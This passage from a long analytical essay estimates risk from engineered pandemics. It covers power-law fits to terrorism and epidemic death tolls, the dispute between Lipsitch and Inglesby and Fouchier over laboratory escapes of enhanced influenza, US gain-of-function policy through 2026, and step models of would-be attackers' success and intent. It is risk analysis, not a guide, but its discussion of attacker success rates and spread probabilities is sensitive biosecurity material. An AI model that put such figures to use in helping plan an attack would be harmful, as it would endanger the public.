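The exponent of 0.5 is unusually low. Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law to 9,101 deadly terrorist attacks since 1968 and got an exponent of 2.38. That exponent describes how often attacks of exactly a given size occur. The exponent for attacks of *at least* a given size is smaller by one, so the figure comparable to 0.5 is 1.38. At 1.38, the chance that an attack kills five billion people is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, hundreds of millions of times lower than with 0.5. Their law strictly holds only from 12 deaths upward, but starting it there changes the result by no more than a factor of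 two. Whether one dismisses the risk therefore depends on whether one assumes that biological attacks resemble terrorism in general or uses the exponent for chemical and biological attacks. The biological lists contain only two fatal incidents, so the 0.5 is probably based in large part on chemical attacks, and chemicals do not spread from person to person.

A more basic problem with the rate of one attack a year is that the formula assumes every attack kills at least one person. If the 42 attacks had followed this formula, about 13 should have killed at least ten people and about four at least a hundred, but the deadliest killed five. Under the formula, the chance that none of the 42 would kill a hundred or more people is 0.9^42, or about 1%.

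The law could still hold if it describes only fatal attacks, since two such attacks are too few to contradict it. But the attack rate must then count only those too. One fatal biocrime in 25 years and one fatal act of bioterrorism in 42 years give a combined rate of about one fatal attack every 16 years, which lowers the extinction estimate from 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ to about 9 × 10⁻⁸ a year.

### Three routes to an extinction risk

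Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried two methods besides the power law. In one, they used the 2008 Oxford survey, whose median estimate of a 2% risk of extinction by 2100 equals about 0.022% a year. In the other, they started with the risk that laboratory research on enhanced pathogens causes a pandemic, by accident or misuse, which they put at 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They multiplied this by a 1-in-10,000 chance that such a pandemic would lead to extinction or something comparable.

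| Route | Guesses in the last steps | Annual risk of extinction | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | None; participants estimated extinction directly | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 4,600 |
| Power law, terrorism | 10% of attacks above five billion deaths lead to extinction | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 700,000 |
| Power law, war | 10% for biological weapons, then 10% for extinction | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 2 million |
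| Laboratory research | 1 pandemic in 10,000 leads to extinction | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.25 million |

The survey figure is about 160 times the power-law figure for terrorism and nearly 14,000 times the lowest laboratory figure. These figures differ partly because they cover different risks. The survey covered any engineered pandemic up to 2100, with whatever technology exists by then. The laboratory estimates cover one kind of research as it stood around 2015, and the power-law estimate covers attackers like those of the past.

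Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their two calculated models leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, which is that technology could put advanced biological weapons within reach of many more people. A survey participant could have accepted both low figures for 2008 and still answered 2% by expecting nearly all the danger to come after 2050. The survey answers may also have been too high, since nobody had tested the participants' judgement and the people who chose to reply may have been more worried than those who didn't.

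Most of the difference between the laboratory route and the power law comes from guesswork about how likely a very bad pandemic is to cause extinction. The paper calls its laboratory-route figure of 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", and the power law implies a much higher one. With α = 0.5, an event that has killed ten million people has about a 1-in-22 chance of killing more than five billion. Multiplying that by the 10% chance of extinction gives 1 in 220. Using 1 in 220 in the laboratory route raises its range to between 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, which includes the power-law figure for terrorism. Whether the two routes agree therefore depends on an assumption for which there are no data.

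### Why the ceiling matters

Planners often want to know the expected number of deaths as well as the chance of extinction. If deaths per event follow a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, the average is infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum. World population is an obvious maximum, but an analyst may choose a lower one, and the estimate can depend heavily on that choice.

Suppose no attack can kill more than *M* people, and treat any attack that would have exceeded *M* as killing exactly *M*. The average number of deaths is the sum, over every possible toll up to *M*, of the chance that an attack reaches that toll. With α = 0.5 and a minimum of one death this gives

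average = 1 + ∫₁^M *x*^(−0.5) d*x* = 2√M − 1 ≈ 2√M

The average is about 2,000 deaths per attack if the ceiling is set at one million deaths, and about 180,000 if it is set at eight billion. Both averages are based on the same observations, and no past attack has come near either ceiling.

More than 99% of the 180,000 average comes from attacks that kill over a million people, although only one attack in a thousand is that large under this law. Half of all attacks would kill fewer than four people. Anyone recording these attacks would see a long series of small ones and an average far below the true one. The largest of *n* attacks typically kills around *n*² people, so the observed average keeps rising as the record gets longer. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) makes this point about pandemics, arguing that when the tail is this heavy, people almost never observe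 the mean and forecasters should predict something else.

With a higher exponent the problem goes away.

| Exponent α | Average deaths, ceiling of 1 million | Average deaths, ceiling of 8 billion | Chance of at least 5 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chemical and biological terrorism) | 2,000 | 180,000 | 1 in 71,000 |
| 1 | 15 | 24 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1.38 (all terrorism) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1 in 24 trillion |

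Readers therefore need the exponent and ceiling to interpret an estimate of expected deaths from attacks. Probabilities of passing a threshold are more robust. With α = 0.5, the chance that an attack kills at least a million people is one in a thousand whether the ceiling is ten million or eight billion.

### What natural pandemics add

Almost no recorded attacks were large, but many natural outbreaks were. Data from those outbreaks can show how severity varies once a pathogen is spreading, but not how often somebody would release one.

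Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million, because a few epidemics killed far more people than the rest. Their fit to the tail corresponds to an exponent of about 0.62, which would make the average infinite if death tolls had no upper limit.

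Since no disease can kill more people than exist, they set the ceiling *H* at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion and stretched the data so that the ceiling moved off to infinity. Leaving aside a small lower bound, their transformation of a death toll *Y* is

φ(*Y*) = −*H* ln(1 − *Y*/*H*)

"Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases" rescales the death tolls of past epidemics so that they have no upper limit. A toll of 150 million becomes about 152 million, four billion becomes 5.6 billion, and the whole world population becomes infinity. The paper then fits a distribution with an unlimited tail to the rescaled tolls and converts the result back. This raises the average from 4.9 million to 7 million deaths per epidemic, because the fitted tail includes disasters larger than any so far. The paper recommends planning for extremes instead of averages, as Dutch engineers do when they set the height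 of a dyke.

The heavy tail is less certain than Cirillo and Taleb's paper suggests. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found that distributions without such a tail could fit them equally well. Cirillo and Taleb's own estimate is also imprecise. Their tail parameter is 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so a 95% interval for the exponent, which is the reciprocal of that parameter, runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.7. The ceiling largely determines the average if the exponent is near the bottom of that range, but hardly affects it near the top.

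Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls and durations for 182 of them. They measured each epidemic's intensity (deaths per thousand people in the world per year) and found that a single distribution with a tail exponent of 0.71 fitted epidemics of very different diseases. They stopped at 1945 because later vaccines and treatments cut epidemics short. Because the number of epidemics varied ninefold over the centuries, they kept the distribution of severity fixed, let the frequency change, and estimated the present rate from the years 2000 to 2019.

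Marani and colleagues corrected their estimates in March 2023, so readers should check which version a later author has used. In the original article, they expected an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza every 400 years and one as intense as COVID-19 every 59 years. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) changed these intervals to 877 and 129 years. The estimated lifetime chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 might have been without countermeasures fell from 38% to 17%, although the summary box of the corrected article still shows 38%.

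Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used the revised distribution to estimate what pandemics cost the world in an average year. They chose to cut the distribution off at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 pandemic, 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, or about 140 million deaths a year at today's population. They also published results for other cut-offs, which few authors in this field do.

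In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) simulated millions of epidemics, accounting for travel, immunity and public health measures, and grouped them into 100,000 possible versions of next year. In these simulations, respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year. Madhav and colleagues' newer World Bank version keeps that average. In it, 1.4% of the simulated respiratory epidemics killed more than 50 million people each and caused 68% of all the deaths.

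| Study | Treatment of the largest events | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | Observed epidemics only | 4.9 million deaths per epidemic |
| | Fitted tail up to world population | 7 million deaths per epidemic |
| Glennerster and colleagues | Cut-off at half the 1918 maximum | $494 billion a year |
| | Cut-off at the 1918 maximum | $712 billion a year |
| | Cut-off at twice the 1918 maximum | $836 billion a year |
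| | No cut-off below extinction | $1,486 billion a year |
| Madhav and colleagues | All simulated respiratory epidemics | 2.5 million deaths a year |
| | Without those above 100 million deaths | 1.4 million deaths a year |
| | Without those above 50 million deaths | 0.8 million deaths a year |

When Glennerster and colleagues remove the cut-off, the value of lives lost rises from $519 billion to $1,283 billion, which accounts for almost all of the increase in their total. Lost economic output rises only from $112 billion to $118 billion, because in their data output losses grow much less than proportionally with deaths. The argument over the cut-off therefore matters to a health ministry, but a finance ministry concerned with output could ignore it.

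The studies also disagree about the basic level of risk. Glennerster and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1% a year, while Madhav and colleagues put it at 2% to 3%. Glennerster and colleagues' estimate works out to about 240,000 expected deaths a year after removing the $1.3 million they assign to each life and their allowance for economic growth and discounting. This is a tenth of Madhav and colleagues' figure. Madhav and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 80 million people, about 1% of humanity, at 0.8% a year, more than double the historical rate that most of the teams in the 2022 tournament settled on.

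In the far tail, however, deaths rise more slowly in the simulations than on a curve fitted to old records. The simulated once-in-a-thousand-years pandemic kills 220 million people, only about three times as many as the once-in-a-century one. An exponent of 0.71 would make it about 25 times as large. The difference is presumably because simulated epidemics run short of people to infect and meet a stronger response, which the fitted curve cannot reproduce. Madhav and colleagues warn that their own assumptions might fail in a massive pandemic, in either direction, because governments might act more forcefully than expected or society might collapse.

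They also exclude deliberate and accidental releases, because these would need separate models of terrorist groups and laboratory practice. Their figure of 2.5 million deaths a year is a useful benchmark for the natural risk, but it should not be included in an estimate of deaths from attacks.

### Whether future attacks will resemble past ones

Every extrapolation here assumes that future attacks will come from the same distribution as past ones. Some evidence supports this. Clauset and colleagues found that the power law for terrorism held through the end of the Cold War, the disappearance of individual terrorist groups and changes in weapons and technology, so it might hold through future changes too.

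But they call it an idealisation to treat attacks as independent draws from one distribution, because many attacks are plainly connected. The pattern also depends on how one divides the data. According to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), attacks with each type of weapon follow a power law with a different exponent, but the power law does not hold when attacks are separated by region or tactic. The overall exponent is therefore an average over a particular mix of weapons and will change if that mix changes.

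The extrapolation also reaches far beyond the data. The deadliest attack in Clauset and colleagues' data killed 2,749 people, and five billion deaths is nearly two million times that number. The deadliest attack in the biological lists killed five, a billion times fewer. Over such a range the mechanism is bound to change. A bomb or a chemical harms the people near it, and killing ten times as many usually takes a larger weapon or more of them. A contagious pathogen can go on to infect people the attacker never reached. If so, small attacks with weapons that do not spread are weak evidence about large attacks with weapons that do, and a straight line extended from one to the other would at best be right by coincidence.

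One way around this is to estimate the chance that an attack starts an epidemic separately from the epidemic's severity, much as Marani and colleagues separated the frequency of epidemics from their severity. Suppose that a fraction *f* of attacks starts an epidemic, and that these epidemics are about as severe as the ones in Madhav and colleagues' simulations, where 0.6% kill more than 100 million people. The chance that an attack kills that many is then 0.006 × *f*. Under the power law with α = 0.5, that chance is one in 10,000, so the two methods give the same result if about one attack in 60 starts an epidemic.

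Both inputs are debatable. About half of the simulated epidemics end after roughly 120 deaths, and a pathogen altered to cause harm might produce a worse mix of epidemics than natural pathogens do, or might fail more often. Better vaccines and faster detection would reduce deaths. Still, people can at least gather evidence about *f*. It has been zero or close to it among the 66 incidents on the lists of biocrimes and bioterrorism, though at least one of Japan's wartime attacks did start a regional outbreak.

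## The dispute over accidents with laboratory-enhanced influenza

Laboratory workers catch the pathogens they study often enough for researchers to estimate a rate, which they can't do for attacks that start epidemics because these are too rare. From 2014, a few scientists used counts of laboratory infections to argue publicly about the danger of an enhanced influenza virus. Although the dispute was about accidental escape rather than attack, it is still the most fully argued attempt to quantify the danger of a deliberately enhanced virus.

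According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, two laboratories altered avian influenza to find genetic markers of spread between mammals, which health agencies could look for in nature. A US advisory board feared that the details would help someone make a weapon, so the researchers paused the work in 2012. In 2014, the US government paused new funding while it assessed the risks.

### One formula, two answers

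Both sides used the same formula:

expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths if it does

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from accident reports by US laboratories registered to handle dangerous pathogens. High-containment laboratories had reported four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year). Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year.

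To estimate deaths, they assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The 60% figure is close to the death rate among known human cases of one avian influenza. In a population of seven billion, that would mean 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The editorial originally put expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year, and an erratum in 2015 raised the top of the range to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because the assumed death rate varies sixtyfold.

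A second set of records, from a US government institute, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work. That is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year, which would imply a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic for each worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called their calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. Laboratories doing this work may be safer than average, and a virus that spreads between animals may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels, which made the rate look lower than it was, and other countries may have weaker safety standards than the United States.

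Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two research groups, replied that historical averages did not reflect the precautions in his Rotterdam laboratory. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he pointed out that none of the reported infections involved a virus. He therefore put the rate of viral infection below one per 70,000 person-years, counting everyone with permission to enter a registered laboratory. He divided this by ten for equipment, training and experienced staff, then cut the result by 65% for vaccination and the remainder by 80% for prompt antiviral treatment. This left a risk of one in ten million per person per year. Since ten people had access to his laboratory, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

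Fouchier also lowered the estimated 5% to 60% chance of spread. He divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because the virus was adapted to animals. On these figures, an infected worker would pass the virus to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

### Where a factor of 40 million comes from

Fouchier's estimated probability of an escape that spreads is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table divides that gap among his adjustments and lists the objections Lipsitch and Inglesby made in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

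| Fouchier's adjustment | Risk divided by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, per person | 14 | Wrong denominator, and no viral infections does not mean a rate below one in 2,044 |
| Better equipment, training and staff | 10 | An arbitrary figure |
| Vaccinated workers | 3 | The historical rate already reflects much of this |
| Prompt antiviral treatment | 5 | The same |
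| Infected workers shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 at best, and only if someone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data, and no use if nobody notices |
| Virus adapted to animals | 2 | Contradicts the reason for doing the research |

The choice of comparison data accounts for a factor of 14. Because there were no viral infections on record, Fouchier took one infection as the upper limit, but the rule of three gives an upper limit of three. Three infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is 0.15%, only slightly lower than the original 0.2%. Even this limit is too low, because many of those laboratories worked only with bacteria. If half of them did, the limit would be 0.29%.

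Counting people instead of laboratories also lowered his estimate of the risk, because the average laboratory in the data had 34 people with access and his had ten. It is reasonable to expect fewer accidents in a smaller group, but access is a poor measure of exposure, since some people with access may hardly ever have gone in. The institute that counted hours of actual work found a rate per worker more than 160 times as high as the rate per person with access.

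Nearly all the rest of the gap comes from Fouchier's credit for precautions, which together divide the risk by about 1.4 million. Each precaution probably helps, and evidence supports some of his individual figures. But he multiplied them as if the precautions failed independently, when treatment and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing an exposure. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, treatment and quarantine would reduce the overall chance of spread only tenfold, even if they prevented all spread from the other nine, whereas Fouchier claimed a 10,000-fold reduction.

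Klotz's 2019 manuscript, *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, quotes a simulation of laboratory escapes that gave a 5% to 15% chance that nobody would detect the release. At those rates, measures that depend on detection could reduce the chance of spread by at most a factor of 7 to 20.

The precautions also protect only the laboratory that has them. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of high containment, wrongly believing it was safe. Good equipment in the original laboratory could not have protected people in the laboratory that received the material. Fouchier later replied, correctly, that none of these incidents caused an infection, but they show that the mistake is possible.

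The last adjustment is small but awkward for Fouchier, because the case for the research was that spread between laboratory animals helps to predict spread between people. If the altered viruses are less dangerous to people than they look in animals, the risk falls, but the markers are also less useful as a warning. Fouchier answered that animal models can still reveal how airborne spread works, even if their results need checking before anyone applies them to people. This is a stronger argument for studying airborne spread than for using the markers as a warning.

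A figure as low as once in 33 billion years is also subject to the problem of model error that Ord and colleagues described. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's reductions are badly wrong and that the true risk in that case is 0.01% a year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The overall risk is then about one in a million a year, which is some 33,000 times Fouchier's figure but still a hundred times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate. A reader who mostly trusts Fouchier can still think the risk small, but his multiplication does not justify calling it "negligible".

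### One laboratory or thirty

Lynn Klotz, a biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, objected that the world has more than one such laboratory. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted Fouchier's chance of infection for the sake of argument and applied it to 30 laboratories working for ten years:

10⁻⁶ × 30 × 10 = 0.0003

0.0003 × 10% chance of a pandemic = 3 × 10⁻⁵

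3 × 10⁻⁵ × 140 million deaths = 4,200 expected deaths

The figure of 140 million deaths comes from assuming that the virus infects a fifth of seven billion people and kills a tenth of those infected. Klotz also gave the chance of at least one escaped infection at two higher accident rates. The same calculation gives the expected deaths at those rates.

| Annual chance of an escaped infection, per laboratory | One laboratory, ten years | 30 laboratories, ten years | Expected deaths, 30 laboratories |
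|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (US accident reports) | 2% | 45% | 6.3 million |
| 0.02% (ten times safer) | 0.2% | 5.8% | 810,000 |
| 0.0001% (Fouchier) | 0.001% | 0.03% | 4,200 |

Klotz divided the 4,200 expected deaths by 30 laboratories and ten years to get 14 per laboratory per year, and argued that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with that many expected deaths. The comparison is a little misleading. An ordinary trial with 14 expected deaths a year would kill roughly that many people most years, whereas the 30 laboratories together have a 99.997% chance of causing no pandemic deaths over the ten years and a tiny chance of causing 140 million. People can reasonably disagree about whether those risks are equally bad, but ethics boards do not normally have to consider a tiny chance of a catastrophe.

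Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, disputed three of the inputs. He knew of "just over a handful" of laboratories doing this work, all with rigorous precautions. Using six laboratories instead of 30 would lower the total to 840 expected deaths. He also thought 140 million deaths far worse than any known influenza pandemic. That is true in absolute numbers, but today's population is much larger. Klotz's assumption that 2% of humanity would die is pessimistic as a central estimate, but it falls within the range of published estimates for 1918.

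His third objection matters far more. Klotz had accepted Fouchier's chance of infection but not his chance of spread, using 10% where Fouchier had at most 0.003%. With Fouchier's figure, the total falls from 4,200 expected deaths to about one. Klotz therefore showed only that a very low chance of infection is not enough to make the research safe, not that the research was dangerous on Fouchier's assumptions. The case for safety also depends on an extremely low chance of spread, which was the least supported part of Fouchier's calculation.

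In the same letter, Fouchier conceded that his factor of ten for extra precautions needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from maliciously removing a virus.

### How many infections go unreported

All these estimates depend on how many laboratory infections become known. Williams and colleagues judge that the known record "dramatically undercounts" them. Few researchers have tried to compile these infections, and those who did used different rules for what to include. In 2022, sewage monitoring in the Netherlands detected poliovirus from a laboratory worker who had no symptoms. Without this monitoring, the infection might never have been recorded.

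In a 2019 manuscript, Klotz compared two US sources on laboratory-acquired infections, counting only those that workers failed to notice or report at first, since those are the ones that can reach the community. Reports under the federal programme for the most dangerous pathogens contained 10 to 14 such infections in 4,067 facility-years, a rate of 0.25% to 0.34%. Incident reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) contained 13, at a rate of 1.6% to 2.8%. For 14 facilities working for five years, the first source implies a 16% to 21% chance of at least one escaped infection, and the second implies 68% to 87%.

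Klotz could not explain the difference. Staff may take less care with milder pathogens, and four of the 13 infections in the NIH reports were latent tuberculosis, which never became active disease. The number of facility-years used to calculate the NIH rate is also partly a guess, because many institutions filed no reports until something serious had happened. The ten clear cases in the first source all involved bacteria, a weakness that favours Fouchier. Neither source measures how often people catch an enhanced influenza virus at work.

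While infection counts understate the danger, raw incident counts can exaggerate it because they include events that release nothing. The blog virology.ws relays Fouchier's example of a computer crash, which a high-security laboratory must record as an incident.

### The assessment for the US government

During the funding pause, the NIH commissioned an independent assessment from Gryphon Scientific (NSABB, 2016). The project's leader summarised it in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016). The team mainly asked how much riskier it was to work with altered viruses than with natural ones, because errors in the accident data would affect both sides of the comparison and largely cancel out.

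The report did give some absolute figures. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who use this assessment as the starting point for their estimate of extinction risk from laboratory research, cite it for a 0.002% to 0.1% annual probability that an accident in US research causes a pandemic. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) quotes one calculation behind such figures. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, but it assumed that three had gone undetected and concluded that a pandemic would follow once every 750 to 5,000 years.

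Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.15% per laboratory-year, close to Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.2%. The two analyses differ more on how likely an infection is to spread. Gryphon estimated that 2% of laboratory infections with seasonal influenza would start a local outbreak and that 20% of those outbreaks would become pandemics, so 0.4% of infections would lead to a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for spread starts at 5%, more than twelve times Gryphon's estimate.

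Klotz thought the 0.4% could be 50 times too low, because one infected researcher might start a pandemic without a separate local stage. He also doubted that 100 laboratories had gone 20 years without an infection, because seasonal influenza often causes few symptoms and a worker who fell ill would probably assume they had caught it from a family member or on the bus. He complained that the chapter gave no sources for much of its data, so readers could not judge how reliable the numbers were.

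Using mostly Gryphon's figures, Klotz calculated 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year, close to the 14 he had calculated from Fouchier's. The match is a coincidence, because the changes in his inputs largely cancelled out. The chance of infection was 45 times higher, the chance of spread was 25 times lower, and he had cut the death toll to 90 million.

### Policy without a number

The US government lifted its funding pause in December 2017 and introduced a review framework for the riskiest projects, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order issued the day before required officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In September, Reason (2025) reported that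 the deadline had passed with no new policy.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways and could seriously harm society. Borderline projects need a full risk-benefit assessment and a review by an independent body. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research.

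The policy's table of covered research refers to a "substantial risk" of dangerous outcomes without giving a probability. Reviewers who shared Fouchier's assumptions could therefore reach the opposite decision on the same project from those who shared Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Reviewing projects one at a time also makes it easy to miss Klotz's point, since 30 projects may each look acceptable even when their combined risk is unacceptable. The policy may improve the count of laboratories, because institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must report every year on relevant work paid for from other sources, although the ban covers only federal funding.

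NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a notice issued on 28 July 2026, kept research already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH wrote its own rules. The notice gave agencies 120 days to write their rules, while the policy's opening section allows 180.

### From accident to attack

The second and third terms of the formula can help with estimates of deliberate release. Casagrande observes that once a contagious virus is spreading in a community, it matters little how the first person caught it. The uncertainty in these terms, including the sixtyfold range in the death rate, also applies to those estimates.

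But Fouchier's low estimate of the chance of spread does not apply to a deliberate release, because it depends on vaccinating, treating and quarantining laboratory staff. Those measures would not protect members of the public who do not know they have been exposed. The 5% to 60% range from models of spread in the general population is a better starting point, provided the virus spreads well between people.

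The estimated chance of a first infection does not apply to deliberate attacks either. Accidents become more frequent as more people do more work, so a rate per laboratory-year makes sense for them. An attack depends on whether someone with access wants to cause harm, and a thousand laboratory-years of careful work are little evidence about that. Someone could also misuse published findings long after the laboratory that produced them has closed. In 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby asked for a separate calculation of the risk of misuse. They said its probability was probably very low but not zero, and gave no figure. Fouchier said that his laboratory had security measures which inspectors had approved but which he could not describe, so outsiders cannot work out how much those measures reduce the risk.

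Gryphon asked how often misuse would have to happen to be as dangerous as accidents. Casagrande answered that one deliberate act every 50 to 200 years would be enough if it secretly infected a member of the public. Because comparable breaches had happened before, the team advised giving misuse as much consideration as accidents.

If accidental infections happen at Gryphon's assumed rate of three in 20 years, this answer implies that each deliberate infection is 7.5 to 30 times as likely as an accidental one to cause a pandemic. Each deliberate infection would then have a 3% to 12% chance of causing one, which overlaps the lower part of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

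Millett and Snyder-Beattie followed Gryphon's advice and doubled the accident risk to account for misuse. But one act of misuse every 50 to 200 years is the frequency at which misuse would be as dangerous as accidents, and the true frequency could be quite different. Misuse once in 20 years would be 2.5 to 10 times as dangerous as accidents, while misuse once in 2,000 years would add only 2.5% to 10% to the accident risk.

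## Breaking a deliberate attack into steps

Analysts can learn little about attackers from accident rates, so some use a step model, which multiplies the number of possible attackers by the probability of each step toward a catastrophe. The model does not require data from past engineered pandemics, because analysts can look for separate evidence about each step, such as records of terrorist plots or natural epidemics.

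Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published a simple model of this kind in 2020, as a chain running from an attacker's intent to a biological event. They wanted to know whether a large number of attackers with few resources is more dangerous than a handful with many. Made-up numbers show why the answer is not obvious. Suppose an attack has five steps, and that 1,000 weak attackers have a 20% chance at each step while five strong ones have an 80% chance. The expected numbers of successful attacks are:

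1,000 × 0.2^5 = 0.32

5 × 0.8^5 = 1.64

The five strong attackers are together five times as dangerous as the thousand weak ones. But if new technology raised the weak attackers' chance of success at every step from 20% to 30%, their expected successes would rise to 2.43 and they would become the more dangerous group. A modest improvement at each step has a large effect on the total because the chances multiply.

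In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a more detailed model for the research organisation GovAI and supported each number with published evidence. The model covers attacks by one to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic counts if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a tenth of the threshold in the expert survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues.

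### Six factors and the evidence for each

The model has six factors. Righetti rated the available evidence for each of them as high, medium or low.

| Factor | Question | Main evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | How many people have relevant education and enough money? | Education and wealth statistics | High |
| Laboratory success | Could they make a known virus in good conditions? | Expert opinion; error rates in other skilled work | Low |
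| Operational success | Would they also manage it in the real world, without failing or getting caught? | Records of terrorist plots and other crimes | Medium |
| Intent | How many would try in a given year? | Past plots; rates of other rare violence; a survey | Low |
| Spread | Would a release kill more than 10,000 people? | Mostly private conversations with experts | Low |
| Deaths | How many would such an epidemic kill? | Records of natural epidemics | High |

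Because the factors multiply, the good evidence for the first and last cannot make up for poor evidence in the middle. If the estimate of intent is ten times too high, the final estimate will be too, even if the count of the world's biologists is accurate.

Righetti scaled American figures up to the world and estimated that there are about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates and 200 million others. The groups need separate treatment because their chances of success differ so much.

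Experts disagree strongly about the chances of success in the laboratory. In an earlier study, a panel of 12 experts put them at 55% to 75% for people with doctorates, while the survey behind some of the model's inputs implied about 11%. Righetti chose 20% for people with doctorates and 1% for graduates, and knew of no public trial that had measured how well novices do.

Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Drawing on past plots and the survey, Righetti assumed that the number still trying halves each time the length of the effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about 32% would reach three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. Righetti made a rough check of this assumption against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. In the survey, most of the graduates' predicted successes came from the few who would persist for at least a year. Technology that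 helped only these people would therefore not help most would-be attackers, who would give up much sooner.

The evidence on operational success comes from other crimes. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured or killed the president, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. Righetti used these success rates as lower and upper bounds because presidents are unusually well protected and the thieves had more resources than a lone attacker would. The bounds, 6% and 78%, are so far apart that these comparisons alone do little to narrow the estimate.

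Intent is harder still. Righetti compared four kinds of evidence, all expressed as attempts per million people a year:

| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year | How Righetti treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme beliefs, combined with how often people act on such beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Past plots with unconventional weapons | About 0.01 | Estimate for science graduates |
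| Attempts to assassinate US presidents, and other rare violence | About 0.1 | Estimate |
| Survey answers about science graduates | 0.01 to 100 | Upper bound |

The highest figure is five million times the lowest. Righetti chose 0.3 for people with doctorates, 0.03 for graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. The figure for graduates is a sensible choice between the two middle rows, but nobody could derive it from the evidence alone.

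Public records leave this factor especially uncertain. For one poison, known incidents in the United States imply about 0.3 attempts a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number was more than ten a year. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a thirty-year average may not match the rate in any particular year. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Governments may have better data on foiled and abandoned plots.

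The spread factor comes from multiplying three estimated probabilities, 40%, 50% and 80%, which gives 16%. Righetti rounded this to about 20% and withheld much of the reasoning for security reasons. In the survey, answers to a related question clustered at opposite extremes, so a median would have matched almost nobody's view.

### From the factors to a result

With all six factors in place, Righetti's model gives these results, with 90% credible intervals:

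| Quantity | Central estimate | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 23,000 to 405,000 |
| Annual chance of an attack | 1% | 0.1% to 8% |
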